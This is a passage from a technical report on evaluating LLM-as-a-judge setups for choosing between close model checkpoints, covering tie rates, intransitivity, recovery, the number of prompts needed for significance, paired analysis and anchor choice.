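These are large improvements, but the definition of a conflict makes the baseline look worse than it is. If both answers score 4 and the judge prefers A when it compares them, TrustJudge counts a conflict. The two results don't contradict each other, because a five-point scale may be too coarse to show A's advantage. A coarse scale therefore raises the conflict ratio even when the judge is consistent, and it would raise it more for late checkpoints, whose scores tie more often.

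Under the same definition, any method that breaks ties can lower the conflict ratio, even if it adds no information about quality. If 20% of pairs have tied scores but a decisive comparison, breaking those ties with a coin would match the comparison half the time and lower the ratio by ten percentage points. Wang, Zhang and Choi's accuracy tests on tied pairs showed that the mean score does better than a coin, but the conflict ratio doesn't measure how much better. A team should count reversals, where the lower-scoring answer wins the comparison, separately from ties.

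Accuracy has a similar problem. TrustJudge raised the share of comparisons that matched the reference labels from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. But a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference label is a win for one answer, so breaking ties would raise accuracy even if half the guesses were wrong.

The intransitivity figures also depend on the size of the sets. Five answers contain ten groups of three, and a contradiction in any one of them counts the whole set as intransitive. In sets of four, Llama-3.1-70B's rate fell from 7.23% to 1.94%.

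Removing ties makes verdicts contradict each other less, but the judge can then no longer call equivalent answers equal. TrustJudge has an optional tolerance that declares a tie when the difference between two answers is small enough. The default is zero, though the researchers recommend a small positive value. For close checkpoints, a team could choose a tolerance at which most rewordings of the same answer tie and slightly better answers still win.

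Scores and comparisons disagree more often when the answers are close in quality. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of pairs when the answers came from six models of unequal ability, but on only 42% when they came from a single model. More frequent score ties may account for some of that drop.

### Circular and incomplete preferences

Intransitivity also increases as models get closer in ability. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two judges compare models within groups of three on 805 instructions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 3.98% of instructions when the three models were far apart in ability, and on 8.45% when they were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate stayed between 21% and 23% regardless of the gap, mainly because it chose answers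 by their position.

Most of these contradictions involve ties rather than circles. The researchers counted a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Without that rule, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fell to 0.25% and 2.86%.

A reliable judge can still give contradictory verdicts when some of them are ties. Suppose answers A, B and C deserve 8.2, 8.0 and 7.8, and a judge can only notice differences of 0.3 or more. It ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C. Both *TrustJudge* and Xu and colleagues count this as intransitive, although the judge has done as well as its sensitivity allows. Comparing close checkpoints will produce many contradictions of this kind.

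When GPT-4-Turbo explained its reasoning before comparing the three close models, its verdicts became less sensitive to answer order but more often intransitive. The number of instructions on which all its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 217 to 301, while the number with intransitive preferences rose from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist without asking for reasoning slightly reduced the number with intransitive preferences, to 64.

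Adding up results across prompts removes most of the contradictions found on single prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in the overall win rates of 20 models when the judge saw each pair in both orders, twice each. They found one cycle when the judge made a single call in random order. Rankings based on one fixed opponent were less stable. Changing the opponent left only 61% of models in the same place on average, though some of the changes may be noise between nearly equal models.

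A high count of contradictions can come mostly from order flips, where the verdict on a pair changes when the two answers are swapped. Feng and colleagues count the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers from one model, the average was 4.08 of the 30 verdicts per question. Those verdicts cover 15 pairs, each judged in both orders. The verdict depended on the order for 25% of pairs, or 3.75 per question, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. Order flips therefore explain nearly all of the total, and a team that deals with them first may have few other contradictions left.

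### Consistent but wrong

Consistency is still informative about accuracy. If a judge picks different winners in the two orders, at least one verdict is wrong. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs, so at least 18% of its verdicts were wrong, and its agreement with the correct labels was among the lowest of the 21 judges. Across 13 judges, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between order-flip rates and error rates on RewardBench 2.

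But that relationship holds only on average, and a low flip rate doesn't show that a judge is right. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo produced few true circles because fixed biases, such as a preference for length, determined its verdicts once swapping had balanced out position bias.

A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes all but one of these consistency tests. It gives the same verdict on every repeat and in both orders, and its preferences never form a circle. If it also scores by length, its scores always match its comparisons. It ties identical answers, and its expected win rate in the same-checkpoint control is 50%. It fails the test with equivalent answers of different lengths, where it always prefers "The jacket costs $60 with the discount" to "$60".

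Current judges are far from this extreme. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges with a single prompt and found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of them. But a judge with any stable preference unrelated to quality would pass the same tests, and a team can only find that preference by checking verdicts against reference labels or by adding the preferred feature to answers deliberately.

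In the running example, the best checkpoint gives the better answer on 440 of 800 prompts. If the runner-up's answer is longer on 500 prompts, the length judge picks the runner-up by 500 to 300, however often the team repeats the test. A judge that picks the better answer only 60% of the time, with independent errors on every call, contradicts itself on 48% of repeats. It still favours the best checkpoint by 408 to 392 on average.

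## Discriminative power: telling two close answers apart

Unlike consistency, discriminative power can't be measured without reference labels, because the team has to know which answer is really better.

### Four measures

The measures apply to answers to the same prompt where the reference labels rate one answer above another.

- The tie rate is the share of pairs on which the judge names no winner.
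- Agreement on untied pairs is the share of the other pairs on which the judge picks the better answer.
- Agreement with ties counted as half gives one point for picking the better answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the worse one, averaged over all pairs.
- Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures. It equals (J − R) / (B − R), where J is the average quality of the answers the judge picks, R is the average quality of random picks, and B is the average quality of the best answers. When the judge ties, the team picks at random.

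Here is an invented example with five prompts and two answers to each.

| Prompt | Quality of A | Quality of B | Judge's score for A | Judge's score for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 | Right |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6 | 8 | Right |

The judge's tie rate is 2/5 (40%). Its agreement is 2/3 (67%) on untied pairs and 3/5 (60%) with ties counted as half. Always picking the better answer would give an average quality of 0.78, and picking at random would give 0.66. The judge's picks average 0.72, a gain of 0.06 over random out of a possible 0.12, so its recovery is 50%.

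Recovery is this high because the judge was right on the two prompts with the largest gaps. If all five gaps were the same size, recovery would be 20%. When gaps are equal, recovery is always twice the agreement (counting ties as half) minus one.

### Why a high correlation can hide a poor judge

A judge's scores can correlate well with the reference labels over all prompts even if the judge can't order the answers to any single prompt, as in this invented example:

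| Prompt | Reference quality of A and B | Judge's scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 and 8 | 8 and 9 |
| Medium | 6 and 5 | 5 and 6 |
| Hard | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |

The correlation is 0.92, yet the judge prefers the worse answer every time. It has only recognised which prompts get better answers.

The within-prompt correlation removes this effect. For each prompt, the team subtracts the average score from every score and the average label from every label, then correlates what is left. In the example, this correlation is −1.

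Under simple assumptions, the within-prompt correlation also predicts recovery. Suppose scores and qualities are normally distributed within each prompt, never tie, and have a correlation of ρ. An answer whose score is one standard deviation above average then has a quality ρ standard deviations above average, on average. The highest of four scores is typically as many standard deviations above average as the highest of four qualities. Recovery, the share of the possible gain captured by picking the highest-scoring answer, therefore equals ρ.

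### Scoring four answers from related models

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) applied these measures to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four ordinary answers. Two were separate samples from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one came from that model with a different system prompt, and one came from a 405B Llama model. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100.

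The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% in the scores. So about 0.41 of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts get good answers, and only about 0.06 from agreement about which answer to a prompt is better.

The judge tied on 66.5% of pairs. It agreed with the labels on 67.6% of the untied pairs, and on 55.2% of all pairs when each tie counts as half an agreement. Recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%), below the 27% that the simple model predicts, and ties probably account for some of the shortfall. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

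The overall and within-prompt correlations are closer when most of the variation is between answers to the same prompt. On a set of mathematics problems with right and wrong answers, only 30% of the variance in the labels was between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

Landesberg also tested whether coarse scores were the cause by rounding the judge's scores to 20 levels. On 3,741 of the prompts, recovery was 20.7% both before and after rounding. But the judge was already using only about 20 different values, so rounding changed very little, and the test can't show how much finer scores would help.

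In a simulation from the same paper, a judge with a fixed amount of noise recovered 57.6% of the possible gain with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Using 20 levels therefore needn't lose much of the gain, and the ties probably arise because the judge gives most answers one of a few scores. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that 61% of the judge's scores in a public sample of closely related data were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg also used the whole-number scores that the judge printed, and using the mean of the judge's score distribution instead might have broken many of the ties.

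### Comparing the answers directly

Landesberg next had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers side by side. The prompt allowed a tie only if the two answers were indistinguishable in quality.

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

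On 3,662 of the pairs, the scores tied even though the labels rated one answer higher. Direct comparison picked a winner on 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy fell from 94.1% when the gap between the answers was large to 66.3% when it was small. The lower figure, about one wrong verdict for every two right ones, is the better guide for late checkpoints.

The recovery figures add no information because both can be calculated from the agreement figures by counting ties as half, doubling the result and subtracting one. That formula is for pairs that all have the same gap in quality between the two answers. The figures therefore seem to ignore how much better one answer was than the other, so the 21.1% here isn't comparable with the 21.0% from the main benchmark.

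The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones, which pair an ordinary answer with one from a model instructed to be unhelpful. These easy pairs don't explain the advantage of direct comparison. If both methods got all 500 right, their agreement on the other 6,500 pairs would be about 57% for scores and 79% for comparisons.

### The opposite result with four answers

Another of Landesberg's experiments suggests the opposite. The judge chose the best of four answers by scoring each one, by comparing all six pairs in a round robin, or by comparing only four of the six pairs. The table shows recovery for each method.

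| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Scoring won with both judges and used less than half as many tokens as the full round robin. This result deserves as much weight as the test on 7,000 pairs because the task is closer to choosing among several checkpoints and the methods were compared using the same judge each time.

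However, the experiment was small, and Landesberg gives no confidence intervals for it. If recovery varies between prompts about as much as in the main benchmark, each figure has a standard error of about 8 points with 100 prompts and about 13 with 40, so the leads of 14 and 11 points could be partly or wholly due to chance. Both judges also did better with four comparisons than with six, which is another sign that the figures are noisy, since the extra two should help.

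### What might explain the reversal

Landesberg also used the comparisons from the larger test to choose the best of four answers on 3,741 prompts. Recovery was 51.3% with comparisons and 20.7% with separate scores, so having four candidates instead of two doesn't explain the gap. This was a rough test, because on average fewer than two of the six possible comparisons were available per prompt.

The reference labels may explain some of it. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, but the labels were not human votes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes the same five sources of answers, including the unhelpful one, and its labels came from GPT-5 scoring each answer once. The test on 7,000 pairs therefore checked GPT-5's comparisons against GPT-5's own scores, so any bias the two share would count as agreement. Landesberg doesn't state which labels the round robin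 used. If they were also GPT-5's scores, GPT-5's separate scoring largely repeated the process that produced the labels, which would help explain why it recovered 79.8%.

Another possibility is that a weaker model produced the separate scores in the larger test. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, as the judge. They also report that GPT-5 could not be run at temperature 0, the setting the later paper gives for its GPT-5 scores. In a separate test on 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the labels, so it would be strange if GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with labels that GPT-5 itself had produced.

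If the separate scores did come from GPT-4.1-nano, the larger test compared a small judge's scores with a large judge's comparisons, and much of the rise in recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% would be due to the better judge. This is an inference, since the paper names GPT-5 for both. It also wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1-mini did worse at comparing answers than at scoring them. Some small judges do score better than they compare, as Llama-3.1-8B did in earlier tests, but with 100 prompts the difference may be chance.

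### Evidence from right and wrong answers

Showing answers together mostly does better in tests that check answers against objective results, which avoid the problem of labels from another language model. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose among their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems. The model rated solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or two in the same prompt. Rating two together improved the accuracy of the final choice by up to 10%, and also did better when both methods used the same number of calls.

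A round robin can also work well, so the format does not necessarily cause the low recovery seen in Landesberg's round robin. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a majority vote of judges preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. Comparing all pairs among eight solutions led to a correct final choice on 75.67% of problems. The maximum possible was 80%, because 20% of problems had no correct solution among the eight.

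Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, separate two reasons why a judge misorders answers. Take one correct and one incorrect answer, and let p be the probability that the judge gives the incorrect one an equal or higher score. This error probability can be split into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance between repeated runs. If p is 0.3, they are 0.09 and 0.21. The variance shrinks when the judge averages more scores per answer. But the judge may settle on the wrong order, in which case p approaches 1 and the remaining error is all bias.

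In one experiment, two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each picked the best of 128 of their own solutions. Scoring randomly chosen groups of four together raised the best accuracy by 2 to 7 points over the strongest alternative on mathematics and puzzles, but made little difference on code. Bias was higher when the judge scored solutions one at a time. This may be partly because the definition of bias counts a tie as an error, which raises the measured bias of any method that ties often. Groups of eight raised the bias on code, possibly because comparing so many solutions at once is harder.

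Repeated scoring brought only limited gains. The researchers estimate that with unlimited repeats, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Results also varied more between runs when the judge compared solutions with similar scores than when it compared randomly chosen ones, probably because solutions with close scores are harder to tell apart.

These results support showing answers together. As with JudgeBench, though, they may not carry over to late checkpoints whose answers are both correct.

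### How easy pairs flatter a judge

Adding easy pairs can make the same judge look far more capable. Landesberg recalculated the main results after including the answers from the model instructed to be unhelpful.

| Answers included | Overall correlation | Agreement on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| The same four and the unhelpful one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

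The judge was right on 98.2% of untied pairs that included an unhelpful answer, which raised the averages without improving its choices among the ordinary answers.

The effect is even clearer in Sood's small sample, where GPT-4.1-nano was the judge and GPT-5's scores were the labels. Sood compared a base model's answers with those of three other configurations on the same prompts.

| Compared with the base model | Pairs | Ties | Right when not tied |
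|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and instructions, new sample | 14 | 12 | 0 of 2 |
| Same model, different system prompt | 15 | 9 | 4 of 6 |
| Model instructed to be unhelpful | 20 | 2 | 18 of 18 |

Overall, the judge was right on 22 of 26 untied pairs, or 84.6%. Excluding pairs with the unhelpful model, it was right on four of eight. Eight pairs are too few to measure how well it separates close answers, and the overall figure doesn't measure that either. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality. That may be true, but nearly all of the evidence for it here comes from pairs so different that a team wouldn't need a judge to choose between them.

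A team should therefore test its judge on answers from its own candidate checkpoints and report both the judge's accuracy and its tie rate. If the team adds obviously bad answers to check that the judge works at all, it should report those results separately.

### Several answers from one model

Landesberg's test is the closest to choosing between sibling checkpoints, but also the smallest. It used four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as labels. The correlation between the judge's scores and the labels was 0.70 overall but only 0.29 within prompts. The judge gave both answers the same score in 69.4% of pairs. It picked the best answer 27.4% of the time, barely more often than chance, and recovery was 2.2%.

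GPT-4.1-mini had recovered 43.6% on 500 prompts from the main benchmark, where the answers came from different models and instructions. A drop is expected with closer answers, and Feng and colleagues likewise found that judges were less consistent when both answers came from one model. But 24 prompts are too few to establish the size of the drop. By the same rough calculation as for the round robin, the standard error is about 16 points, so the true recovery could easily be 20% or 30%. The simple model predicts 29% from the within-prompt correlation.

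The labels are also least reliable when the answers are this close. If GPT-5.2 can't rate such similar answers consistently, even a perfect judge would often disagree with its labels. Several independent labels per answer would help separate the judge's errors from label errors.

Answers from the same model aren't always hard to tell apart. The judges in Singh et al. and Buvanesh et al. also chose among samples from one model, and they did much better than chance. Those samples included right and wrong solutions, so the gaps in quality were often large. Two checkpoints can differ in the same way on some prompts, for example when one makes a factual error and the other doesn't. A judge will be most useful on those prompts and much less useful where both answers are good.

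### How much stronger judges help

Landesberg had five judges score the answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts from the main benchmark.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Agreement on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
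| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

The choice of judge made a large difference. Recovery was within six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, so the simple model works well here. The overall correlation was always higher than the within-prompt correlation.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate on untied pairs, but GPT-5.2 tied far less often. If ties count as half, agreement is about 70% for GPT-5.2 and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4. A team that looked only at untied pairs would have missed a difference of more than 20 points in recovery.

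GPT-5.2's lead may be exaggerated because GPT-5, a model from the same family, produced the labels. None of the five is a current frontier model. The ordinary answers also still vary more than those of most sibling checkpoints.

More recent evidence suggests that even a strong judge makes some errors that repetition doesn't remove. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose among eight of its own attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line benchmark. It compared summaries of the attempts, so it may have missed details. With more scoring, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks on which at least one attempt had succeeded. For the two small models with 128 solutions, the average gap was 14.3 points. The tasks and numbers of attempts differ too much to attribute the smaller gap to the stronger judge.

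Using a different model as the judge may remove some of these errors. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues found that having other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, instead of Qwen3.5-4B itself, could reduce the bias. A team that trains its checkpoints with one judge has some reason to try another when selecting among them. Recalibrating the original judge's scores can't correct a wrong ranking if it preserves their order.

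## From answers to checkpoints: how many prompts a small gap needs

A judge that often misranks two close answers can still identify the better checkpoint over hundreds of prompts, as long as its errors don't favour either checkpoint. But those errors shrink the measured lead, and a smaller lead takes many more prompts to confirm.

### How errors shrink a lead

Suppose one checkpoint gives the better answer on a share p of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer with probability q, whichever checkpoint wrote it. The checkpoint can win a prompt because its answer is better and the judge is right, or because its answer is worse and the judge is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

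observed win rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

In the running example, with p = 0.55 and q = 0.70, the expected win rate is 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.52, which matches the 416 wins out of 800 calculated earlier. A perfect judge would give an expected win rate of 55%, and a judge that guesses at random would give 50% however good the checkpoint is.

Suppose instead that the judge is biased towards the runner-up, recognising the best checkpoint's better answers with probability q − d and the runner-up's with probability q + d. The best checkpoint's expected win rate then falls by exactly d. In the example, a d of 0.02 lowers it from 52% to 50%. A judge that is right on 68% of the best checkpoint's better answers and 72% of the runner-up's therefore can't separate the two, however many prompts the team adds. If the bias is any larger, adding prompts makes the team more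 confident in the wrong checkpoint.

Using several judges doesn't help if they share a bias. Gera and colleagues compared judges' win rates for 59 systems with human votes and found that most judges strongly favoured one model, Athene-70B, and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56).

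Some of their judges also gave more extreme win rates than people did, although the formula predicts win rates closer to 50%. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often did so more than 90% of the time. Human votes contain errors too, so the human win rates may be too close to 50%. The judge may also favour the general style of strong systems even when a particular answer is no better. That helps when the stronger system has that style, but the stronger of two siblings may not.

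### How many deciding prompts

The sign test is the simplest way to check whether a lead could be luck. It counts only deciding prompts, those on which the judge names a winner, and calculates how likely a count at least this lopsided would be if each verdict were a coin toss.

With a one-sided 5% test, a checkpoint that is no better has at most a 5% chance of passing. With 80% power, a checkpoint with the assumed win rate has an 80% chance of passing. If w is the observed win rate expected from the judge, the number of deciding prompts needed is

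n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

For a win rate of 55%, this gives 617 deciding prompts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure. The 55% here is the win rate according to the judge. If 55% is instead the true share of better answers and the judge is right 70% of the time, the team should expect a judged win rate of 52%, which takes about 3,860 prompts.

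| Judge's accuracy | Win rate if the true share is 55% | Deciding prompts | Win rate if the true share is 60% | Deciding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% | 15,450 | 52% | 3,860 |
| 70% | 52% | 3,860 | 54% | 960 |
| 80% | 53% | 1,720 | 56% | 430 |
| 90% | 54% | 960 | 58% | 240 |
| 100% | 55% | 617 | 60% | 153 |

The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving either the true lead or the judge's margin over guessing quadruples the number of prompts. Raising the judge's accuracy from 70% to 90% doubles that margin, which saves as many prompts as doubling the true lead.

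A team that already has its prompts can calculate the smallest difference that a test on them can reliably detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends doing this before deciding whether to run the test. With 800 deciding prompts, the smallest detectable win rate is about 54.4%. If the judge is 70% accurate, a checkpoint must be truly better on 61% of prompts to reach that win rate, which is a large gap between late checkpoints.

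Choosing a checkpoint takes less evidence than proving that it is better. In the running example, with 800 randomly drawn prompts and an unbiased judge, the best checkpoint comes out ahead about 87% of the time but passes the sign test only about 30% of the time. If the team has to pick one of two checkpoints and either mistake would be equally bad, it should pick the leader even when the lead isn't significant. With about 1,690 prompts, the right checkpoint would come out ahead 95% of the time. The team needs the full 3,860 when it has a default, such as the last checkpoint, and wants strong evidence before replacing it.

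The one-sided test also assumes that the team decided beforehand which checkpoint might be better. If either could be, a two-sided 5% test needs about 4,900 prompts at a 52% win rate. Five checkpoints make ten pairs, and testing all of them raises the chance that at least one pair will appear to differ by luck. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, tests every pair and can correct for this with Holm's procedure, which requires the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.5% instead of 5%. A pair with a 52% win rate would need about 8,300 deciding prompts to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold.

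### What ties cost

Allowing ties helps when the two answers really are equal. Suppose half of the prompts have no better answer, and the best checkpoint is better on 55% of the rest. If the judge is right on 70% of the prompts that do have a better answer, the best checkpoint wins 52% of them. A judge that must always name a winner picks at random between equal answers, which lowers the overall win rate to 51%, so the team needs about 15,450 prompts. If the judge correctly calls the equal answers ties, the team needs 3,860 prompts with a winner, or about 7,720 prompts in all.

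Ties between unequal answers waste prompts, and pointwise scoring produces many of them. If t is the share of ties and a is the judge's accuracy on the other prompts, the number of prompts needed is roughly proportional to

1 / [(1 − t)(a − 0.5)²]

The matched-pair test in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives the tie rate and the accuracy on untied pairs for each protocol. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs and were right on 75.2% of the rest, which gives 0.402 × 0.252² = 0.0255 in the denominator. Direct comparisons tied on 3.9% and were right on 81.1% of the rest, which gives 0.961 × 0.311² = 0.0929. By this estimate, separate scoring needs about 3.6 times as many prompts as direct comparison. For a checkpoint that is truly better on 55% of prompts, separate scoring needs about 6,050 prompts and direct comparison about 1,660.

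The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Neither protocol favours a checkpoint, and ties are equally common whichever answer is better.
- Both accuracies carry over to the team's own answers.
- The same judge produced the scores and the comparisons. The paper names GPT-5 for both.
- The team turns each pair of scores into a win, loss or tie, instead of averaging the scores.

The assumption about accuracy could be wrong in either direction. The test included 500 easy pairs, and if both protocols got all of those right, leaving them out would raise the ratio from 3.6 to about six. But comparison was right on only 66.3% of the closest pairs that the scores had tied, and at that accuracy it would itself need about 6,000 prompts.

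The assumption about bias matters most, because comparison can amplify a judge's preference for one style. With these accuracies, a true share of 55% becomes 53.1% with comparisons and 52.5% with scores, counting only the deciding prompts. A bias of 3.1 points would cancel the lead under comparison, and 2.5 points would cancel it under scoring. So if comparison increases the bias by more than about a quarter, it can pick the wrong checkpoint where scoring would still pick the right one.

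### Pairing the scores and resampling the prompts

A team that averages scores should first subtract one checkpoint's score from the other's on each prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference as

SE = √(Var(A − B) / n), where Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is usually large for sibling checkpoints, because they tend to score low on the same prompts. Suppose each checkpoint's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across prompts and a correlation of 0.8. With 800 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.075 points if the team treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but 0.034 if it pairs them. With pairing, a lead of 0.08 points is 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.1. Without pairing, the team would need five times as many prompts to get the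 same precision.

Wang recommends paired analysis generally because it adds power without new data. It makes no difference to pairwise verdicts because they already compare two answers to the same prompt.

The formula counts each prompt once, but a team often has several verdicts per prompt because it judged each pair in both orders, repeated the calls or sampled several answers. These verdicts aren't independent. With 800 prompts judged in both orders, treating the 1,600 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 1.25 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. If the two orders always agree, the correct figure is 1.77 points. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recent work found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

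Resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap, avoids the problem:

1. Average all the verdicts or score differences for each prompt into one number.
2. Draw 800 prompts at random from the 800, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the win rate or average difference on the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

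With five checkpoints, the team should use the same drawn prompts for all five in each round to preserve the pairing. It can also record how often each checkpoint ranks first. If some prompts are closely related, such as ten questions about one document, the team should draw whole groups instead of single prompts.

The interval accounts for the random choice of test prompts and most of the randomness in the answers and verdicts, but not for the judge's bias, which is the same in every resample.

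### When the mean score and the win rate disagree

A win rate measures how often one checkpoint scores higher than the other, while a mean score also depends on the size of each lead, so the two measures can rank the checkpoints differently. If checkpoint A scores 0.02 higher than B on 60 prompts and 0.10 lower on another 40, A's win rate is 60%, but its mean score is lower by (40 × 0.10 − 60 × 0.02) / 100 = 0.028.

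Whether to trust the mean gap or the win rate depends on what the gaps represent. If A is slightly better phrased on 60 prompts but makes a factual error on 40, B is the better checkpoint for most purposes. But if the judge uses its scale unevenly, a gap of 0.10 may be no more serious than one of 0.02, and the mean then depends too much on a few prompts. Very small gaps can also have the wrong sign, and a win rate counts them as much as large ones.

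The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise that ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and then adds up the ranks of each checkpoint's wins. In the example, A's 60 small wins take ranks 1 to 60, which sum to 1,830, while B's 40 larger wins take ranks 61 to 100, which sum to 3,220. B comes out ahead, as it does on the mean, but the result would be the same whether its wins were by 0.03 or by 3.

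Using the size of the differences can also save prompts. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the Wilcoxon test needed 930 prompts to detect a small lead, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Their judges gave verdicts in five grades, from a clear loss to a clear win. If judges give only wins and losses, the Wilcoxon test has no advantage because there are no sizes to rank.

People's verdicts also depend on the protocol. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover had Alpaca-7B, a small model, write 64 answers to each instruction. One reward model trained on ratings and another trained on comparisons each picked the best answer. Human judges then assessed the two sets of picks on 553 new instructions to measure each set's win rate against an older OpenAI model.

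| How people judged | Gain from the ratings-trained picker | Gain from the comparison-trained picker |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating answers separately | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each way of judging favoured the version trained on the same kind of feedback, and the pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge. But the evidence that the ranking reversed is weak. The 5.9-point lead under comparison is about two standard errors, calculated without pairing, and the 0.7-point lead under rating is well within the noise. There is better evidence that a clear lead under one protocol almost disappeared under the other.

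If a team trained its checkpoints on comparisons, a pairwise judge may reward the same qualities that training reinforced, while separate scores show little gain. Adding prompts won't settle the disagreement, because each protocol may be precisely measuring a different kind of quality. The team has to decide which protocol is closer to how people will use the model.

### Comparing through an anchor

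With many candidates, teams often compare each one with a fixed model, called an anchor, instead of comparing every pair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five judges compare every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts, which produced 866,250 judgments. They then used each model in turn as the anchor and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the one from all the pairs.

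The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. According to one judge, the strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about how the others compared. With that judge, Kendall's tau between the anchor-based ranking and the full ranking was 0.14 higher for the best anchor than for the worst. Agreement with human rankings differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge, which is at least as large as the difference between the best and worst judges.

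The researchers call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the anchor differ. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any anchor. A sign test that needs 617 informative prompts would therefore need 1,372 prompts with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the 750 in the benchmark.

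Close checkpoints will probably do worse than this. If the judge is consistent and gives only wins and losses, an anchor separates two answers only when its own answer falls between them in quality, which happens less often when the two are nearly equal. If it happens on 20% of prompts, getting 617 deciding prompts takes about 3,100 prompts in total. A direct comparison of the two answers can also use the other 80%.

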